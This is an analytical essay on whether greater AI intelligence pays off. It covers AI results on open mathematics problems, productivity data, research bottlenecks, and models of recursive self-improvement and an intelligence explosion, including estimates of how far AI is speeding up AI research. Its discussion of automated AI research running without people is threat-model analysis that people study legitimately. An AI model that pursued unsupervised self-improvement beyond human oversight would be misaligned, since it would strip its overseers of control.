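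Mentions measure fame rather than difficulty, but many able people have usually tried and failed to solve a famous problem. At the same pace, the other 68 problems would run out in about 13 months, and after that even a far more able system could not raise the count. As with the tests of language models, a slowdown on this list would not show that greater intelligence had nothing left to do in mathematics.

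djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that prove a general claim false) made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against what some people suspected, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, some of which a machine might find by trying huge numbers of cases without much insight.

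OpenAI's results show a similar share. On 6 October the company released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 78 of the 372, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples. About 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions, and another 27 per cent settle special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it was given.

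Each result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber normally gets. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing, each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000 with those attempts included. That is much less than the salary of a mathematician who might spend years on one problem.

Some of the solutions combined ideas from distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. Part of the gain may therefore come from breadth, since a model trained on nearly every field can try a specialist's trick on thousands of problems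 the specialist has never heard of.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains the problem and its history.

When a globe turns, every point moves except those on its axis. The axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation, which means the rotation maps it into itself. In any space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself if the coordinates can be complex numbers. Mathematicians use such lines to break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces.

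The problem asks whether something similar is always true in infinitely many dimensions. The standard example is a space called ℓ², in which each point is an infinite list of numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. One transformation of this space shifts every number one place to the right and puts a zero at the front. Lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace, because shifting such a list gives another list that begins with zero. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator, a transformation that cannot stretch any list by more than some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace. (A closed subspace contains the limit of any sequence of its points that has one. The zero list alone and the whole space don't count.)

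Mathematicians had been answering parts of this question since at least 1954, when Aronszajn and Smith proved that every operator in one important class has an invariant subspace. Victor Lomonosov greatly extended their result in 1973. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without invariant subspaces, but only on spaces outside the class that includes ℓ². Two specialists, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, announced in 2013 that the answer for ℓ² was yes, but withdrew their proof within days after a gap was found. Enflo posted another argument for yes in 2023.

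Not every operator has an invariant subspace. Claude constructed a counterexample as the limit of operators built from larger and larger blocks, each of which acts on finitely many dimensions and sends every vector to zero when applied enough times. To prove that the limit has no invariant subspace, Claude assumed that it had one and derived a contradiction.

Part of Claude's idea came from OpenAI. In October, OpenAI had constructed an operator with no hyperinvariant subspace. A hyperinvariant subspace is one that is invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one. (Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result.) This was an easier goal than Claude's. OpenAI's construction separated its blocks with projections that commute with the operator, and the range of any such projection is an invariant subspace. Claude instead joined copies of the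 same block with small disturbances. It read OpenAI's construction on 5 November and had a proof on 14 November.

In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself describes rebuilding the computer version of the proof and running it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement covers ℓ² and every other space the original question was about.

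### Why mathematics rewards extra intelligence

Everything needed to prove a theorem is already in the axioms and earlier theorems, so a mathematician doesn't need new measurements and doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or a telescope to become free. Thinking takes up almost all of a project's time, so faster or better thinking speeds up almost all of the project.

Proofs have also become easier to check. In the programming language Lean, a computer accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. People still need to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took experts months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a version that a computer can check, in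 13 million lines of Lean. Automatic checking also makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning.

Mathematics has many open problems of every difficulty. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 and invites anyone to set an AI agent to work on one. Many problems stay open because few people have tried them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, hoped that modern methods would solve the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the status of 111 problems on his list changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, though mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

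A supply of problems like this can make progress look sudden. Suppose there are a thousand problems at each level of difficulty and people have solved all those up to level 10. A machine that improves from level 2 to level 10 proves nothing new, and an observer might conclude that its extra ability has zero returns. If it improves by one more level, it proves a thousand new theorems. If harder problems are rarer, each further level adds fewer theorems, but the machine doesn't have to be much better than the best mathematicians to produce many new results.

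The Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly a problem can move from the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve to the top. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes asking Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but it did prove that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6 per cent. Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof. A little over three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis.

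Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. People could perhaps have found Claude's five-page counterexample with one more good idea, but no person could have written out a proof this long, because it required speed and patience as well as insight.

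### Theorems and practical results

Solving a famous problem doesn't by itself change anything outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. One of them is a faster way to calculate Fourier transforms, which engineers use to process sound, images and radio signals. The usual method takes about n log n steps for n data points, and the new one raises the logarithm to a power just below 1. For a billion data points, the usual method takes about 30 billion steps, and the new one would save less than one step if each method needed exactly the number its formula gives.

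Aaronson thinks dismissing the results for this reason would be a mistake. He expects that once people, or AI models, understand the new ideas in all 372 papers, they will find uses for some of those ideas, because mathematics has always led to advances in the rest of science and technology eventually. The practical returns may therefore be large but late, in which case the economic figures for 2026 would show almost none of them.

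In computer security, too, discoveries have grown faster than their effects. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that people and AI systems found many more software flaws in 2026, with AI responsible for most of the increase in some projects. The number of flaws that attackers used grew much more slowly. Finding a flaw mostly takes thinking, but using one also takes a target and a reason to attack, and attackers may already have had more flaws than they could use.

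### Output and productivity in the third quarter

Productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that productivity in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In December, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised that estimate to 2.4 per cent. The output of nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, or about 1.2 per cent over the three months.

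These figures are good but not extraordinary. Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. The current cycle began about three years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all of the improvement over the previous one.

Such totals can rule out the most dramatic claims about AI and productivity. At 2.4 per cent a year, output per hour takes 29 years to double. If AI had already doubled the average worker's productivity, the figures would clearly show it.

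Productivity figures are much less useful for detecting a moderate effect. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up 1 per cent of all working hours. Work that used to take 100 hours then takes 99.5, a one-time productivity gain of about 0.5 per cent. The December revision alone changed the estimate by 0.3 percentage points. Nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI, so an effect of this size could easily go unnoticed among the usual fluctuations.

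The growth in output is an even poorer measure of what AI can do. Part of it came from companies' spending on AI data centres and equipment. A new data centre counts as output when it is built, even if the machines inside never do anything useful. Statisticians also count only what people pay for, so a proof that anyone can read for free adds nothing directly, however valuable it may become.

It is also too early to compare the mathematical and economic results fairly. OpenAI's 372 papers, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace paper all appeared after the third quarter ended. The last two came from internal models that other companies could not yet use. Smith made his comparison in July, when the gap already existed but was smaller.

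### When thinking is only part of the work

The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, attributes the slow economic effect to bottlenecks such as governance and other "frictions". An AI might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to test it on patients, and a regulator would have to approve it.

If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes

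1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten months, of which thinking takes four. If the thinking became instant, the other six months would remain, so the project would be only 1.67 times as fast. But better thinking may also shorten the other work, as the last column of this table assumes.

| Speed of thinking | Speed of the project, other work unchanged | Speed of the project, other work halved |
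|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 2 times as fast | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.56 | 2.94 |
| 100 times as fast | 1.66 | 3.29 |
| Instant | 1.67 | 3.33 |

In the middle column, doubling the speed of thinking gives more than a third of the total possible gain, while going from 100 times as fast to instant adds almost nothing. The values in the last column follow the same pattern but level off twice as high.

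Better thinking could halve the other work by improving the choice of experiments. Suppose the six months consist of successive experiments, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The team needs ten of them on average. If better planning raises the chance to 20 per cent, the team needs five, and the six months become three. At 40 per cent, they become a month and a half, and with instant thinking the project is 6.7 times as fast as it was. If the first experiment always succeeded, the project would be 16.7 times as fast, which is the limit because someone still has to do one experiment.

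Amodei expects the marginal returns to intelligence to behave roughly this way. They look low at first, while other inputs limit the result, and rise as intelligent agents get around those limits, for instance by designing better experiments or building faster laboratories. His view and Teslo's are compatible in the short run. They would differ over time only if the frictions were ones that no amount of intelligence could remove, such as laws that voters want to keep.

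The same formula explains much of the contrast with mathematics. If thinking takes up 99 per cent of a mathematician's project, thinking 100 times as fast makes the project 50 times as fast. The same improvement makes the ten-month project only 1.66 times as fast.

### Too few facts

The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, thinks the limit lies in what reasoning can do. In his view, we know a few scattered facts about the world, and intelligence fills in the gaps. This can work extremely well in programming, mathematics and most office work, which are regular enough to reason about and where results are easy to check. But most things that matter depend on complex systems, where the gaps are too irregular for anyone to fill by reasoning, and a better reasoner doesn't create new facts. Sosin concludes that superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be "incremental".

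The mathematical results refute the stronger claim that people are already near the limit in every kind of reasoning, but they don't refute him, since he made an exception for mathematics. In 2025 Smith had suggested a narrower claim, that people may be near the best possible level at a few things, such as intuition and judgement. He wrote that Terence Tao, one of the greatest living mathematicians, seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like an ordinary clever person if asked where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better at choosing a restaurant than an ordinary clever person.

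Sosin is right that reasoning can't replace observation, but he underestimates what it can do with the same observations. The atmosphere is a standard example of a complex system, yet Google DeepMind's model predicts hurricane paths better than trained forecasters do. An intelligent agent can also decide which facts to collect next. In the ten-month project, the experiments were no faster, but the team needed half as many because it chose them better.

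Sosin is in effect describing a shortage of data, which is another bottleneck. The practical difference between his view and Teslo's is the remedy. If Teslo is right, governments could get much more out of AI by changing rules and institutions, whereas if Sosin is right, new rules would help mainly by letting people measure and test more things.

### Slow adoption

A simpler explanation is that most companies have not yet learned to use AI well. Smith observes that most people use it every day but still work much as they did before. A company that gives its staff a chatbot saves a little time on each task. To gain more, it may have to change who does what, which records it keeps and what it sells, and those changes take longer than introducing a chatbot.

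Suppose AI eventually raises output per hour by 20 per cent in every company that reorganises around it, and companies employing 5 per cent of workers reorganise each year. National productivity then grows about one percentage point a year faster for 20 years. Even though each company gains a lot from AI, the effect on national productivity in any single year is modest.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If adoption is the problem, companies that reorganise early should do much better than their rivals, and growth should rise even if AI stops improving. If rules and physical work are the problem, early adopters should also be held back, except in industries where thinking is most of the job. If Sosin is right, even companies with few rules to follow should gain little wherever they deal with complex systems.

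National figures are too coarse to test these predictions. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 per cent over the year, while productivity in all nonfarm businesses rose by 2.4 per cent. We would expect this gap if physical work were holding AI back, but manufacturing productivity also barely grew between 2007 and 2019, before companies could use AI of this kind.

### Smith's three routes to growth

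Smith accepts that Chollet may be right and that machines may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He argues that AI could still transform the economy in three ways, none of which requires it to be smarter than the smartest person.

One is copying. The number of human minds depends on how many children people have, and birth rates are falling. Companies can run more AI agents whenever they build more data centres, and they can pay for these out of what the existing agents earn. Smith compares this to finding a way to make land in the middle of a city. With robots, the same would apply to physical work. However, extra copies run into bottlenecks, as faster thinking does. If the ten-month project has six months of tests that must happen one after another, a million more agents will not shorten the tests, though they could run a million other projects at the same time.

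Another route is tacit knowledge, the skill that workers have but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith believes nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how the company makes them, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. Chinese refiners of rare-earth metals have built up similar skills over four decades. Smith imagines American refiners fitting their workers with smart glasses and gloves and their plants with sensors. An AI could then study the recordings and suggest small improvements. Many trials would fail, but the refiners might catch up in far less than 40 years. If he is right, AI would remove one of the bottlenecks that slow the spread of new technology.

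His third route is the most speculative. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of how people communicate, with little success, and then language models learned to write like people without anyone finding such laws. Smith suspects that other things, perhaps including economies, turbulent air and some materials, follow regularities too complicated for a person to grasp, which he calls "cloud laws". Groups of people could not easily find them either, because each person would have to grasp part of the pattern and explain it to the others.

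This directly answers Sosin, who treats complex systems as places where reasoning fails. Language is a good example for Smith, but language models learned from an enormous amount of text, and economies provide far less data about recessions. Nobody knows how many complex systems resemble language rather than the weather a month ahead.

Smith presents cloud laws as a benefit that doesn't require greater intelligence, because they would come from a computer's ability to hold huge amounts of data in memory at once. But finding patterns that no group of people could find is clearly a form of greater intelligence. His first two routes would still work if intelligence stopped at the level of the most capable people, while the third, cloud laws, would require intelligence beyond that level.

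## AI research done by AI: diminishing returns in a feedback loop

AI research produces better AI, which can then do more research. By contrast, better planning can shorten a drug project without making the planners any cleverer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for a version of the AI research loop that needs no people. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that such a loop would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

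When each gain in a feedback loop is smaller than the last, the total depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Later gains may soon add almost nothing, or the total may become enormous if the gains shrink slowly enough. Growth can even speed up while ideas get harder to find.

### Three values of k

Yudkowsky explains the feedback loop by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons, and k was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Chicago, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

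The delay between generations matters as much as k. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and the reactor could not keep going without them. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, an AI that improves by rewriting its software can complete each round of improvement much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

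Yudkowsky describes three scenarios for a similar k in AI. In one, k is below 1 and the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose an AI that puts w units of mental work into improving itself gains log₁₀ w units. Investing 1,000 units gains 3. Reinvesting those 3 raises the total gain to only 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this scenario, people can build an AI as able as von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of such AIs achieve only logarithmically more than one, so companies would find it cheaper to hire people. If n of them did 1 + log₁₀ n times the work of one, a million would do only seven times as much.

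The results in mathematics count against this scenario, at least for copies that work on separate problems. OpenAI's model would presumably have solved about twice as many problems if the company had given it twice as many similar ones. But a million copies working on a single problem might still be little better than a thousand.

If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", in which AI would gradually raise the economy's growth rate and no single system would contribute more than a tiny share. The world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Yudkowsky has in mind here the views of the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would double somewhere between once a month and once a year.

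If k is far above 1, an explosion follows. Humans have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could use its gains to make equivalent improvements to itself. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI's growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

### Chalmers's answer

The philosopher David Chalmers defended a similar argument in *The Singularity* (2010). It relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in designers' intelligence leads to a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. He considers the objection that returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent and so on. The total gain would then level off at 21 per cent. However, the total depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink.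 If each gain were nine-tenths of the one before, again starting at 10 per cent, the total would level off at 165 per cent.

Chalmers replies that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while most people have invented nothing comparable. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence in one generation of AI might therefore lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next. He adds that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with much faster hardware, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

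The Turing example is weak because it shows only that, for the ablest people, some inventions lie on the steep part of the S-shaped curve, where a little more intelligence helps a lot. The next step for a later generation of AI might lie on the flat part, where it helps little. Ord also points out that "10 per cent more intelligent" has no clear meaning without an agreed scale. Chalmers's point about speed is stronger because computer speed has a scale, but extra speed helps only if AI researchers don't spend most of their time waiting for things that faster computers can't speed up.

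### The standard growth model

Economists avoid the problem of scale by measuring research effort and its results. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply a standard model of this kind to AI software. Let S be the level of the software, where doubling S means getting twice as much out of the same computing power. They keep computing power constant and assume that AI does all the research, so research effort grows in proportion to S. Leaving out the computing power that experiments need, and choosing suitable units, the model is

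dS/dt = S^λ · S^(1−β) = S^(1+λ−β)

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent if research effort stays the same. The exponent λ measures how much added research effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.35, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 27 per cent.

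The growth rate of S is S^(λ−β), so it rises as S grows if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is larger than 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, r is 1.2. Doubling research effort then raises the speed of progress by only 52 per cent, so returns to effort diminish. Ideas also get harder to find as S grows. But each doubling of S still raises the growth rate by 7 per cent, because the extra effort more than makes up for the harder ideas.

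When r is below 1, growth slows down, but the total can still become large. The solution for S, starting at 1 with a growth rate of 100 per cent per unit of time, is

S = (1 + (β − λ)t)^(1/(β−λ))

In the table, β is always 0.5. When λ is 0.35, r is 0.7, and after ten units of time S is 2.5^(1/0.15), or about 450.

| Case | λ | S after 5 units of time | S after 10 units | Growth rate after 10 units |
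|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort never increases | – | 12 | 36 | 17% |
| r = 0.7 | 0.35 | 42 | 450 | 40% |
| r = 1 (steady exponential growth) | 0.5 | 148 | 22,000 | 100% |
| r = 1.2 | 0.6 | 1,024 | infinite | infinite |

When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 11 per cent longer than the one before. Software ends up far behind where steady exponential growth would have taken it, but more than 12 times as good as it would be without the loop. Proving that r is below 1 would rule out acceleration in this model, but not a 450-fold improvement. In Yudkowsky's fizzle, by contrast, the gains nearly stop after one round.

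The infinite result in the last row can't happen in reality. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions in any finite system slow growth long before that point, so the curve becomes S-shaped. Dan Oblinger, a reader of an earlier Forethought report, compares this to designing circuits that multiply numbers. Engineers made them much better for a while, but each way of making chips has a best possible circuit. He suggests that the distance between the first self-improving AI and the best possible one may matter more than how fast AI covers it.

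### Research that needs more and more researchers

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity had not grown any faster.

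In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that AI would have to keep improving quickly through many generations to far surpass human intelligence, and that supporters of the hypothesis have not given good enough reasons to expect this. He thinks the evidence is against it. Ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, physical limits apply, and in games such as chess, exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains.

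Thorstad is right that supporters need to show why growth would last, and Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained explosive growth a strong assumption. The evidence from chess is less convincing because it depends on the scale used to measure skill. Steady gains in Elo mean exponential gains in the odds of winning.

Falling research productivity also doesn't determine whether AI research done by AI would accelerate. If research effort and its results both grow steadily, r is the number of times the result doubles for each doubling of effort. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. If chips had designed their own successors and done work in proportion to their transistors, progress would have accelerated despite the 18-fold fall in productivity. The figures for the whole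 US economy give an r of only about a third. So r varies greatly from field to field, and neither estimate is for AI software.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Most later work relies on an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) put r at about 1.4 for computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises what is in pictures. This means that each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. Results for other kinds of software were mixed.

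Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the growth of research effort with progress in several areas of AI and computer science. They concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which would make r greater than 1. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of r to allow for limited computing power and raised it because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. Their final range was 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that progress would speed up at first.

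They then simulated what would happen if a company could replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software could probably improve between a million-fold and 10¹⁶-fold before reaching its limits. They give a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent pace. About half of that progress came from growing computing power, so matching three years of it through software alone would take six years' worth of software advances.

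Davidson and Houlden use a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute, or six years of recent progress, might turn 30,000 AIs that do research as well as the best human experts into 30 million that think four times as fast. Each of the 30 million would be better than the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and the median one. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its exact numbers.

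There are also good reasons to doubt the estimates of r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (a 2026 paper) points out that the estimates measure how efficiently developers train models but not how efficiently the models run afterwards. Computing power was also growing quickly in the years they cover, so some of the progress attributed to ideas may have come from that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when it doesn't. If computing power had stayed fixed, researchers might never have learned how good it was.

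A newer model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), has a stricter condition for an explosion. It separates progress that makes AI more efficient from progress that makes it more capable, and gives each its own r. Growth accelerates only if both are above 1, so a very high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other.

### Computing power for experiments

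AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need computing power that better software doesn't supply. In Davidson and Houlden's full model, a share α measures how much AI labour matters relative to experiments, and r becomes λα/β. If labour and experiments matter equally, α is one half, and an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7. In that case, growth slows throughout, but software still improves 450-fold.

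This version assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments to some extent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also considers the case in which extra thinking eventually stops helping without more experiments. Useful research effort then has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, but in that case a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion too. The paper considers this fairly implausible. Otherwise, software would still improve, but its growth would keep slowing once effort reached the ceiling, as in the first row of the table.

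Eth and Davidson think there may be ways round the shortage. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need in the past, so the same computers could run more and more of them. But small experiments can't replace large ones if an idea like the transformer shows its value only at a large scale. Training each new generation of AI can also take months, which slows the loop much as the late neutrons slowed the reactor in Chicago, though Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training too.

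### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

METR found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

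METR found no strong diminishing returns so far, according to Mowshowitz. But outsiders can't check the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most here, because Anthropic removed it from the public version, along with most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's result surprised some experts, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

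Doubling the pace of progress seems to take far more than twice as much research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. If half of normal progress comes from more computing power and half from better software, and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to advance three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in software rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

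Returns to research labour diminish steeply, yet in one year Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress. This doesn't show that r is above 1, because progress speeds up when AI first takes over part of the research, whatever r is. If r is below 1, the pace then falls back unless computing power or the number of researchers grows fast enough. To tell whether r is above 1, researchers would need to see whether progress keeps accelerating after AI does most of the work, which will be hard to judge because the supply of chips is growing too.

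Other measures vary widely, partly because they track different things. A typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) infers from a similar figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), people said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

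By August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and computing power to matter more as other limits disappear. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that, in OpenAI's November figures, researchers' use of agents had risen about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's. The levelling-off is what we would expect if computing power were the limit, but researchers might also be running larger or better-chosen experiments.

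AI is much better at some parts of research than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running models.

### Goals that are hard to measure

An automated researcher needs a way to tell whether a new model is better than the old one. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI working alone in a data centre would therefore improve only at what it can measure there. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

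Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programmers' code is on the internet, but for most other work the internet holds only descriptions and advice. He compares training on these to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example doesn't help if no examples exist. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning no public record shows each step founders take to raise money from investors.

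In his view, simulations would not solve the problem, because their designers would have to know how real customers, voters or enemies would react. Even in programming, automatic tests can mislead. Reed reports that the people in charge of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that pass one popular test. If a new model raised its pass rate from 80 to 90 per cent only by producing more solutions that those people would reject, the automated researchers would count it as progress even though nobody using the model would notice an improvement.

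METR's measurement has this weakness because it covers tasks with clear right answers. The gap between tests and real work also appears large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models should complete 80 per cent of the time, based on their test scores, with the length companies see in their own research. The predicted length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

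One reply is that AI researchers could invent a system that learns new skills quickly, then release it into the world to practise. Reed doubts they could recognise the best way of learning without a varied set of real problems to try it on. We should therefore expect many false starts, but the task isn't impossible. Games, programming and mathematics already offer varied problems with clear answers, and a method that learned quickly in all of them might well work elsewhere.

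Reed still expects superintelligence, but he thinks it will come through years of use in ordinary companies, where mistakes have real consequences. He also thinks the owners of good records of real work will have more power than they realise. If he is right, the feedback loop can still run, but outside fields with quick and reliable tests it will run only as fast as feedback arrives from the real world.

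## Cases in which more reasoning gives worse results

If Reed is right, an automated researcher that sees only its test scores might work harder and produce less useful models. But clear cases of negative returns are rare. The best known come from a guessing game, political disputes over data, language models that reason for a long time, and training that aims at an imperfect score.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

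In the game economists call a beauty contest, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The name comes from a newspaper competition that John Maynard Keynes compared to the stock market. Readers had to pick the prettiest faces, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice, so readers did better if they guessed other people's taste and ignored their own.

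If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best number is two-thirds of that, 33.3. A player who expects the others to work that out should pick 22.2, and one who expects them to go a step further should pick 14.8. After k steps the answer is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. Zero is the only number that everyone could pick without anybody wishing they had picked a different one.

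*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares contests that two business newspapers and a German science magazine held in 1997. *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* (Bühren and Frank, 2009) describes another, for readers of a chess website. The table gives the winning target in each contest and how far from it an entrant would have been after one, two, three, four or infinitely many steps of reasoning.

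| Contest | Entrants | Target | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 1,476 | 12.6 | 20.7 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 12.6 |
| Spektrum der Wissenschaft | 2,728 | 14.7 | 18.6 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| Expansión | 3,696 | 17.0 | 16.4 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 16.0 |
| ChessBase | over 6,000 | 21.5 | 11.9 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 11.6 | 21.5 |

(The lowest number that Expansión allowed was 1, so its last column is for 1.)

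The best of these answers always came after two or three steps of reasoning, and each further step made the result worse. In the chess contest, zero was almost twice as far from the target as 33.3.

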